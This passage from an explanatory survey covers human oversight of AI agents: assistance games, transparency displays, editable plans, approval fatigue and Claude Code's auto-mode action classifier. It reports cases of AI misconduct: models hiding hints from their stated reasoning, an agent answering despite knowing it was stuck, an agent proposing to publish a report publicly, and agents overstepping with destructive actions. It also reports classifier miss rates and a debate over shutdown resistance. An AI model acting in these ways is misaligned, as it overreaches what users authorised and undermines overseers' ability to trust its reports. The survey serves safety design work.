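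Stuart Russell, one of the developers of assistance games, replied that a method for learning preferences is progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also argued that the machine would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. Yudkowsky answered that learning doesn't help with shutdown if the rule leads to the wrong goal.

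Russell's argument is strong when the machine is still uncertain and its prior includes the person's real preferences, but much weaker when the prior rules those preferences out, which designers can't easily check. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes making deference an objective in its own right. Deference and three other safety objectives, including keeping the off switch accessible, have much larger weights than the task, so becoming certain about the task wouldn't give the machine a reason to resist. The designer would still have to specify deference correctly.

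### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Either can place or break blocks, and both gain a point for each change that brings the house closer to the plan and lose one for each change that takes it further away.

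The team first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly in response to rewards. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The shared reward also depended on what the person did, which made it harder to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped. Even after several adjustments, the PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

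AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. That kind of tree search needs to know what each move leads to and how good the result is. In an assistance game, both depend on the person's hidden plan, so a neural network predicts two things from the history of play:

- the type of block that the plan has at each position
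- the person's next action

The assistant uses these predictions to search through simulated sequences of actions and choose a promising one. It then trains the network on what happened and on the choices the search produced. After training, the network did just as well without the search, so the assistant's advantage over PPO didn't come from extra calculation during play.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other also had supervised fine-tuning on recordings of an expert helping people build. The table shows the results when each assistant helped a simulated person build houses that weren't in the training set.

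| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

This test favoured AssistanceZero, which had trained with the same simulated person, so the study with real people is better evidence. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

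Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it removed the others at that height. The assistant inferred how widely to apply the correction from what the correction implied about the plan, so a designer didn't have to write a rule for this.

The fine-tuned assistant was a fairly weak baseline, because it was trained on recordings of only nine sessions with an expert helper. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test an assistant trained on human ratings, which they considered hard to apply to single steps in Minecraft, where it is difficult to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up.

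### Choosing a model of the person

To train an assistant this way, developers need a simulated person for it to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight of these human models. Two learned to build well by pursuing the reward, and one of these approximated the noisily rational person of the cup-and-bottle example. Three imitated recordings of real people, and three combined imitation with tree search, using a method called piKL. The table shows the two reward-based models and the best predictor from each of the other two types. Models with lower prediction error gave higher probabilities to what real people did when building alone.

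| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with tree search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models built far too quickly and predicted people's actions poorly. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated, as in behaviour cloning, and it fell behind real builders. Adding tree search to imitation made the predictions slightly worse but the pace much more realistic. Assistants trained with these combined models also worked best with the other simulated people, so the team used one in the study with real participants.

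All the recordings came from 18 sessions with five people, so it is encouraging that the assistant could help people outside that group. But building a house from a visible plan is an unusually well-defined task. Someone cleaning up a downloads folder has no plan like that and may change their mind partway through.

### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in a similar way. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a description of the user's task. One language model would play the user and another would judge the result. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user might miss.

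*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies an assistance game to existing language models without further training. Its method, REVOIR, weighs the value of a question against its burden, much as Dong and colleagues' method does, but also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct the assistant after it acts.

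This can make acting first the better choice. Suppose an agent is 70% sure what the user wants, and that answering a question and making a correction each reduce the user's utility by 0.1. Asking always reduces utility by 0.1. If a correction completely fixes the mistake, acting first reduces it by only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 on average. An irreversible deletion can't be corrected, so the agent should ask before deleting.

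REVOIR behaved this way in a test on ambiguous questions. When simulated users could correct its answers, it needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while all the other methods compared needed more. In a second test, an agent planned cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the current users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions in this task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Giving a model more time to reason didn't have this effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings.

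REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in the cooking test it had to ask all its questions before it started. The simulated users also knew what they wanted and could recognize a wrong answer. A real person who asks an ambiguous factual question may not notice that the assistant has answered a different one, in which case they won't correct it.

### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant can also try to increase the person's empowerment, meaning their influence over what happens next, without inferring their goal, as AvE did for the lander's pilot. One measure of empowerment is the mutual information between the person's next action and the future, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what comes later. The mutual information is one bit if the person has two equally likely choices that lead to different results, and zero if everyone would do the same thing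 next.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this to code completion in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. To prepare the training examples, they cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

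Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.55, so the assistant learns to stop after three. The method doesn't require ratings or a guess about what the program is for. However, the probability gives only a rough estimate of an upper limit on empowerment.

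With a simulated programmer, this training raised the success rate on competition problems by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try the assistant and a model without this training that was limited to short suggestions, without telling them which was which. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the empowerment assistant.

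The empowerment assistant also made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333. People accepted roughly 17 of these on average, compared with 21 from the other model, so they seem to have preferred the empowerment assistant partly because it interrupted them less. The study's threshold was only about 0.06, so the assistant often suggested text that was far from certain. Comparing it with an assistant that made equally few suggestions would show more clearly whether choosing predictable text matters.

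All the experiments used competition problems, which differ from everyday programming. Ellis and colleagues also warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment instead of the user's would seek power. Even when the approach works as intended, it limits how much an assistant can do. In the downloads folder, the assistant would favour keeping every draft of the lease, because deleting one removes an option. That protects a user who might need the old drafts but doesn't help one who wants them deleted.

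## Showing the user what the system believes and intends

A user may stop an agent from deleting a duplicate file because only the agent has compared the two copies. Seeing the comparison would help the user decide. Users also need such information early. An operator who discovers that a robot arm has chosen the wrong object only when the gripper closes on it has to undo most of the movement to correct the mistake.

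### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides what an operator might need to know about an agent into three levels. The levels are based on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. The table applies the levels to two examples.

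| Level | What the operator learns | Agent cleaning up a folder | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | It is about to move two lease drafts to the Trash | It is moving towards the bottle |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Both drafts are older than the signed lease | The operator has been steering right, and a plate blocks the way to the cup |
| 3 | Predicted result and uncertainty | The user can restore the drafts for 30 days | It will reach the bottle in three seconds, and there is a 30% chance that the operator wants the cup |

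In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but an operator doesn't always need all three kinds of information about an agent. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. More information also means more work for the operator, though good graphics can reduce that work.

Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency always to increase trust. If an agent is unreliable, a good display should make people trust it less. The display should help people accept the agent's good proposals and reject its bad ones. Suppose 80% of an agent's proposals are right. An operator who accepts everything makes the right decision 80% of the time. If a display helps the operator reject half of the wrong proposals and only 5% of the right ones, that rises to 86%. But if the display makes the operator more suspicious in general, so that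 they reject half of the wrong proposals and 20% of the right ones, it falls to 74%.

### Movement that reveals the goal

A robot can show its goal by how it moves. Researchers call a movement predictable if someone who already knows the goal would expect it, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. If two cups stand side by side, a straight path to the left one is predictable, but an observer can't tell which cup the arm is heading for until it is close. A path that first swings out to the left is longer but more legible.

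*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual measure of legibility. At each moment, an observer assigns some probability to the robot's real goal, given the movement so far. Legibility is the average of these probabilities, with more weight on the early ones:

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(goal | movement up to t) / Σ f(t)

Here f(t) is the weight at time t. Suppose we check at four moments, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path, the observer assigns the left cup probabilities of 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95, so the legibility is 0.60. On the curved path, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99, so the legibility is 0.82. Both observers end up nearly certain, but the one watching the curved path could have objected much sooner.

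*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act on their prediction of a robot arm's goal. Legible movements made the robot seem easier to interpret, made the interaction more fluent and gave people a greater sense of collaboration. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), other studies found that legible movement can also lead people to give more informative feedback, though its effect on feedback quality was still largely unexplored.

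Besides lengthening the path, exaggeration can make a movement less predictable, as *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out, so a person who already knows the goal may wonder why the arm is swinging wide. Even a robot whose goal is obvious can surprise people by jerking or suddenly changing its route.

Because a robot under shared autonomy has no goal of its own, *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that its movements should reveal what it believes the operator's goal to be. The direction of movement shows which goal the robot has inferred, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. This may help operators of blended systems, who see only the combined result of their own input and the robot's. If the robot wrongly infers that the operator wants a bottle rather than a cup, exaggerating its movement towards the bottle takes the arm further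 from the cup but makes the operator more likely to notice the mistake at once.

### Displaying the inferred goal

A screen or a voice can state the inferred goal directly. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking*, tested how much a robot arm should disclose. Their software inferred the operator's target from camera images and joystick input, and blended its own commands with the operator's. Each participant used the arm in six conditions:

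- joystick control without assistance
- assistance with no display of the inferred goal
- a simple visual display, with one box on a tablet screen around the inferred target
- a full visual display, with a box around every candidate, its name and a confidence score, coloured from red for low confidence to green for high
- simple speech, which named the inferred target whenever it changed
- full speech, which gave the name and confidence of every candidate above 40%

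All five assisted conditions used the same method of inferring and blending, so any differences between them should come from how people reacted to the information. The 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, did two tasks. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, six objects lay in a cluttered space, and participants had to put three of them into the right recycling bins in a set order.

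Belsare and colleagues measured alignment, the share of the time that the inferred goal matched the goal the participant had been given. If the inferred goal was the bottle for 4 seconds of a 20-second trial in which the participant's goal was the can, alignment would be 80%. They also counted how often the inferred goal changed during a trial, and called these changes corrective inputs because the inference depended on how the person steered. The count measures corrections only indirectly, since it would also include changes caused by careless movements.

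In both tasks, all four displays significantly improved alignment and reduced the number of changes compared with assistance that had no display. The four displays did not differ significantly from one another, although a study of 25 people could miss small differences.

People must have given the software better evidence of their goals, since the software itself didn't get better at inferring them. An operator who wants the can but sees a box around the bottle knows immediately to steer more clearly towards the can. Without the box, they have to work out from the arm's movement whether the software has inferred the wrong goal, and may push against the arm when the inference was right.

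This also suggests why showing the full belief added so little. The operator already knows the goal and mainly needs to know whether the arm has inferred it correctly, which a single box shows. A shift in the arm's estimates from 70% bottle and 15% can to 60% and 25% wouldn't change how the operator should steer. The confidence scores would be more useful if the two leading candidates were almost tied, because a single box looks the same at 35% confidence as at 95%.

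Trust followed a different pattern from alignment. On a seven-point scale, the simple visual display raised trust in the sorting task from 4.56 to 5.52, the only significant increase in either task. In the shelving task it raised trust from 4.40 to 5.28, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants' preferences depended on the task:

| Preferred condition | Shelving | Sorting |
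|---|---|---|
| Joystick without assistance | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance, no display | 8% | 4% |
| Simple speech | 12% | 16% |
| Full speech | 0% | 8% |
| Simple visual | 24% | 48% |
| Full visual | 52% | 16% |

One participant liked seeing the confidence scores in the shelving task because they helped explain the robot's thinking, but in the sorting task "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". With six objects close together, the boxes and scores probably made the one box that mattered harder to pick out.

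Full speech was unpopular in both tasks. One example message from Belsare and colleagues, with two candidates, is 21 words long and would take about eight seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The inferred goal may change before the message ends, and the operator can't skip to the important part as they can on a screen. Some people liked the simple spoken version because it let them keep their eyes on the arm. Belsare and colleagues have not yet tested the displays with people who have motor impairments, who might have different preferences.

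### Explanations that users can edit

An operator who sees a box around the wrong object knows that something needs correcting and already knows how to steer, but someone training a classifier may see that it has misfiled an email without knowing what to change. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, addressed this problem by making the explanation editable. Their program, EluciDebug, sorted messages about hockey and baseball into two folders. For each message, it showed which words affected the prediction, how much each one counted, and how the folder sizes contributed.

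A separate chart listed every word the classifier used, with a bar for each sport. Users could add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. Arrows then showed which predictions had become more or less confident, and an undo button reversed any change.

The classifier used a method called naive Bayes, which multiplies together the probabilities of a message's words appearing in each folder. It estimates the probability of a word as

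(p + F) / (sum of p and F over all words)

F is the number of times the word appears in that folder's training messages, and p is an extra count, usually 1, that prevents a probability of zero. Dragging a bar up increases p. Suppose the classifier knows ten words, which appear 40 times in total in each folder, and "goalie" appears once in hockey and never in baseball. Its probability is 2/50 = 0.04 for hockey and 1/50 = 0.02 for baseball, so it is twice as high for hockey. If the user raises the word's extra count for hockey from 1 to 11, its probability for hockey becomes 12/60 = 0.20, ten times that for baseball. EluciDebug also adjusted p as new training messages arrived, so that a user's edit didn't gradually lose its effect.

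Kulesza and colleagues tested this with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The classifier started with only ten labelled messages, and each person had 30 minutes to improve it. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Final F1 score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
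| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34 points | 0.16 points |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

F1 combines precision and recall, as the Ask-F1 score does for an agent's questions. One point is a hundredth of its range. People using EluciDebug added an average of 34.5 words to the classifier and removed 8.2, including most of the ten it started with. They didn't report a higher workload, and they rated their version as more helpful.

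The EluciDebug group scored 52% higher on understanding, but some of that advantage may come from the test. It asked people to explain how a classifier would sort 12 new messages, and only the EluciDebug group received a chart of important words. The largest difference was on words with no obvious connection to the topic, which the chart would have made much easier to identify. Despite its explanations, EluciDebug taught people little about the effect of folder size, on which they scored only 1.8 out of 8.

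Labelling alone did better in one comparison. During the experiment, the labels-only classifier used just the ten most informative words. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the labels-only group, which had labelled almost four times as many messages, reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the EluciDebug group. Editing an explanation is therefore most useful when examples are scarce or when someone wants a specific change, and a person who can easily label 200 messages may do better to label them.

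Edits can also have effects that the user didn't expect. *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier study in which people could change the keywords that an email program used to choose among five folders. For 60% of the 30 people with usable records, the classifier was more accurate than one trained without these edits, but the difference in accuracy ranged from a gain of 54 percentage points to a loss of 46.

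The program highlighted in red every message whose predicted folder had changed. With few training examples, one small edit could change the predictions for most of the inbox, producing what Stumpf and colleagues called a "wall of red". Of the 43 participants, 12 complained about this and another 16 complained that the program learned too little from their edits. A good explanation of the keywords couldn't fix either problem. As with brushstrokes in Crayons, users need each correction to have a visible effect without disturbing everything else.

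### Editable plans

An agent that books travel or compares prices can show the user its plan, though it has no short list of keywords to adjust. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that does this. The agent writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan. While the agent works, the screen shows which step it is on and what it is doing in the web browser. The user can pause the agent and use the browser themselves.

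A plan can reveal a misunderstanding even if the instruction was clear. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. Searching Amazon would be a sensible first step, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official charger. The user can change that line of the plan in a few seconds instead of discovering the mistake after the order arrives and having to return the charger.

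Twelve people tried the system on several tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. At least seven edited plans before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences. Several found editing easy, and one found it easier than writing a plan from scratch.

Most participants also tried to change something while the agent was working, because they hadn't foreseen every choice it would face. This was less reliable. Three were disappointed that the agent hadn't taken their changes into account, and one felt it already had a fixed idea of what to do. An editable plan that the agent doesn't follow may be worse than an uneditable one, since the user will think they have corrected the problem. Some participants wanted changes to the plan to be more visible, which would at least let them check whether the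 agent had accepted an edit.

Participants varied a lot in what they read. One went through all the code and screenshots, while another glanced at the results. Five found the plans too wordy or thought single steps contained too much. Participants generally preferred screenshots to text when checking the work, and after working on another task, two had trouble working out what the agent had done.

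Mozannar and colleagues also used a simulated user to test how much outside guidance helps an agent. The agent, built on the 2024 model GPT-4o, answered 30.3% of 162 research questions correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question. It asked that user for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent gave none, so the improvement doesn't come only from better plans. Current models are far stronger and would probably gain less from such guidance.

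### Seeing what the model is working from

A language model bases each reply on its context, which includes earlier messages in the conversation, so a rejected idea or a mistake can affect later replies. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone preparing for job interviews. The model wrongly adds "proficient in C++" to the person's résumé, and might later ask practice questions about C++. The user could tell it to forget the claim, but in an ordinary chat they can't check whether that worked.

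Li and colleagues built Contextify, which displays a conversation as a map of connected messages. Users can edit a message, exclude it from the context or start a branch from it. By default, a branch receives the main conversation up to the point where it split off, but nothing from other branches. The software can suggest a new branch when the topic changes, and the user decides whether to create it.

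Six people used Contextify and ChatGPT for 15 minutes each to design a product. Two mostly kept the main thread tidy. One explored several options in parallel, keeping the overall goal in the context while moving detailed constraints in and out. The other three preferred to leave most of the organizing to the software. People opened branches for side questions that they didn't want to affect the main conversation, and wanted to go back to an earlier message when recent ones hadn't helped.

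Li and colleagues concluded that participants felt in control mainly because they could see what was in the context, and less because they could change it. One participant valued being able to tell which information the model would receive. But for short tasks the map wasn't worth the effort, and some participants said they would forget to branch without a prompt. They also wanted options besides accepting or rejecting a suggestion, such as setting it aside for later. Because the study had only six participants and used such short tasks, it is better evidence of what users might want than of how much the map would help them.

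The map shows what the model receives but not which parts of it affect the reply, and better interface design can't remove this limit. Excluding the C++ claim ensures that the model won't read it again, but if the claim stays in, the user can't tell whether it influenced the next question.

### When explanations mislead

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reviewed a series of studies and reported that as agents became more transparent, people consistently performed better and found the agents more trustworthy. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), a group that included three of the same researchers, reported less encouraging results in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. People supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes. Some suggestions were wrong, and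 the researchers counted people who accepted those as complacent.

In the first experiment, people had information about their current route but not about the suggested alternative. Seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent. But when the agent added information that was hard to interpret, they became more complacent again, performed worse and judged less accurately how far to trust the agent. In the second experiment, people had information about both routes. The agent's reasons then made little difference, but the ambiguous information again seemed to make people more complacent, and they decided faster.

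Unclear information can lead people to accept more bad advice, possibly because they assume that the agent has taken into account the details they can't make sense of. The experiments also suggest that a reason is most useful to someone who can compare it with something else. Wright and colleagues recommend giving operators more information about their surroundings to offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. For the two lease drafts, a link that opens both files may protect the user better than a longer explanation of why the agent considers one of them obsolete.

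People who notice a problem don't always act on it. One Magentic-UI user saw that the agent was looking for aquarium prices on an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted the result anyway. The system was transparent enough for the user to spot the problem, but checking the official website would have taken more effort than accepting the answer.

An explanation can also be false. EluciDebug's chart contained the numbers its classifier used, so changing the chart changed the calculation. A language model's stated reasoning is generated text, and it can leave out something that determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular option. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude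 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

Both models are old, so these rates may not apply to current ones, and a planted hint isn't the same as the influences on an agent's everyday work. But a user reading the reasoning would have had no sign that anything was missing. Users may also be more inclined to accept an answer when it comes with a careful argument.

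Honest reasoning doesn't guarantee appropriate action either. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but answered anyway, so a user who read only the answer would have missed the warning.

A plan is easier to check than a stated reason because a user or another program can compare the plan with what the agent does. If the accepted plan is to move two drafts to the Trash and the agent starts permanently deleting a third file, the difference is visible whatever explanation the agent gives. Software can check for such differences at every step, even if the user has stopped reading.

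## Keeping the person attentive while the machine does the work

After an agent has made forty sensible moves in a row, users are understandably tempted to stop reading, because checking the next move takes time and will probably turn up nothing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and on flight decks, where missing the one bad move can be very serious.

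### Why reliable automation weakens its supervisor

Automation tends to leave operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that it also makes them worse at both tasks.

Even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Plants sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but this is a weak remedy because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" when designers chose the computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator then can't follow the computer's reasoning as it happens and can judge only whether the result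 looks acceptable.

An operator who takes over from an automatic controller needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The controller may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't know about it. When the autopilot itself failed, the jet fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific and recovered only seconds before it would have hit the water.

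Kaber and Endsley call people in this position "out of the loop", meaning that they no longer control the system directly. Endsley and a colleague had tested the effect in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a specialist. After the program failed, people took longer to make decisions, which was associated with poor awareness of the situation. The effect depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought it most likely occurred because people had stopped working through the problem and become onlookers.

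A 2014 meta-analysis looked for this pattern in 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. More automation went with better performance while everything worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34). Workload and awareness of the situation both tended to fall, though less consistently. The trade-off was much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, but only a few experiments covered that change. If the same is true of agents, a user who sees two lease drafts marked as near-duplicates and decides what to do with them should stay more alert than one who is asked to approve a deletion.

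Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested a similar contrast with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control room. For half of them, the software prevented collisions by itself, moving one aircraft in a converging pair 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs converging at the same altitude, and the students had to judge which would come too close. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

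Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the simulation required aircraft to stay five nautical miles apart. Both groups resolved about the same number of missed conflicts, so the more automated version mainly delayed its users. They also raised fewer false alarms. Professional controllers might do better, and Griffiths and colleagues note that some other experiments have found no such effect.

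### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Supervising a software agent is slightly different from working in a control room, where an operator waits for something to happen. The user of a coding agent, for example, may have to answer a permission request every minute. Users develop approval fatigue, even though such frequent requests ought to keep them involved.

Anthropic measured this effect in its coding agent and reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

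The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Approval fatigue explains only part of this, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have recognized the danger. Others may not have cared, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. People working on their own projects might well read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

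The decline over a session is also hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. And the comparison counts only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate.

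In Anthropic's usage data, which come from people doing their own work, users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 out of 100 prompts were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A more informative finding is that many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

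Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

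### Fewer and larger decisions

The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge because it covers the whole task and the user sees it before the work starts, when they aren't yet busy with something else. For the downloads folder, one plan to sort 38 files by year and move two lease drafts to the Trash could replace forty separate requests, and the two drafts would stand out.

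The gap between 3% and 39% doesn't prove that people catch more dangers in plans. A plan contains more to disagree with, and many of the rejections were probably about taste or scope, as when Magentic-UI's users edited plans to add their own preferences. Still, rejecting a plan because it covers the wrong files shows that the person read it.

Approving a plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude's next idea was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, a step nobody would have put in a plan. Users who approve only plans therefore need another check on individual steps.

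### Screening actions automatically

The classifier in the August study is part of Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team plans that month. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version worked:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
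2. For other actions, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. It treats anything the agent decided to do by itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, "cancel my job" doesn't authorize the agent to search a shared computing cluster and delete the job with the most similar name, which could belong to someone else.

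Anthropic tested that version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The fast filter flagged 8.5% of them, and the full process blocked 0.4%. In a second test, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the full process missed 17%. Those cases are a small sample, but they are more realistic than invented commands.

Suppose ten out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. Someone who approves every action by hand has to find those ten among 10,000 prompts. With these error rates, the classifier would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who looked only at those 48 would have good reason to read each one, because one in six would be dangerous. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

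Most blocks don't reach the user. The agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and usually finds a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. This fallback has the weakness Bainbridge described, because the user has to take over without having followed the work. It also brings back the stream of prompts that the testers handled badly, though the user at least knows by then that something unusual is happening.

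Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar classifier at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. This one can open files before deciding, since a command that runs a script may be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the 40% covers all actions in their organizations, while the classifier reviews only the small share that existing rules don't settle.

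Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions their classifier misses, so their figures are evidence that it reduces interruptions but don't establish whether it is safe. They did check its consistency. If it allowed the same action six times and blocked it four, they usually found its instructions were too vague.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is sensible, but it is hardest to follow for people who have stopped reviewing everything else, because they will have had little recent practice and may not know what the agent did in the previous hour.

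### Making people decide before they see advice

Another remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs, one that delayed the advice and one that showed it only on request. In their experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice only came with an explanation. They still followed it some of the time, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

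This fits the finding that people recover better from failures when they have been choosing the actions. Bainbridge similarly noted that people follow instructions more slowly and less smoothly than a sequence they have worked out themselves. But deciding first means doing the work twice. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer.

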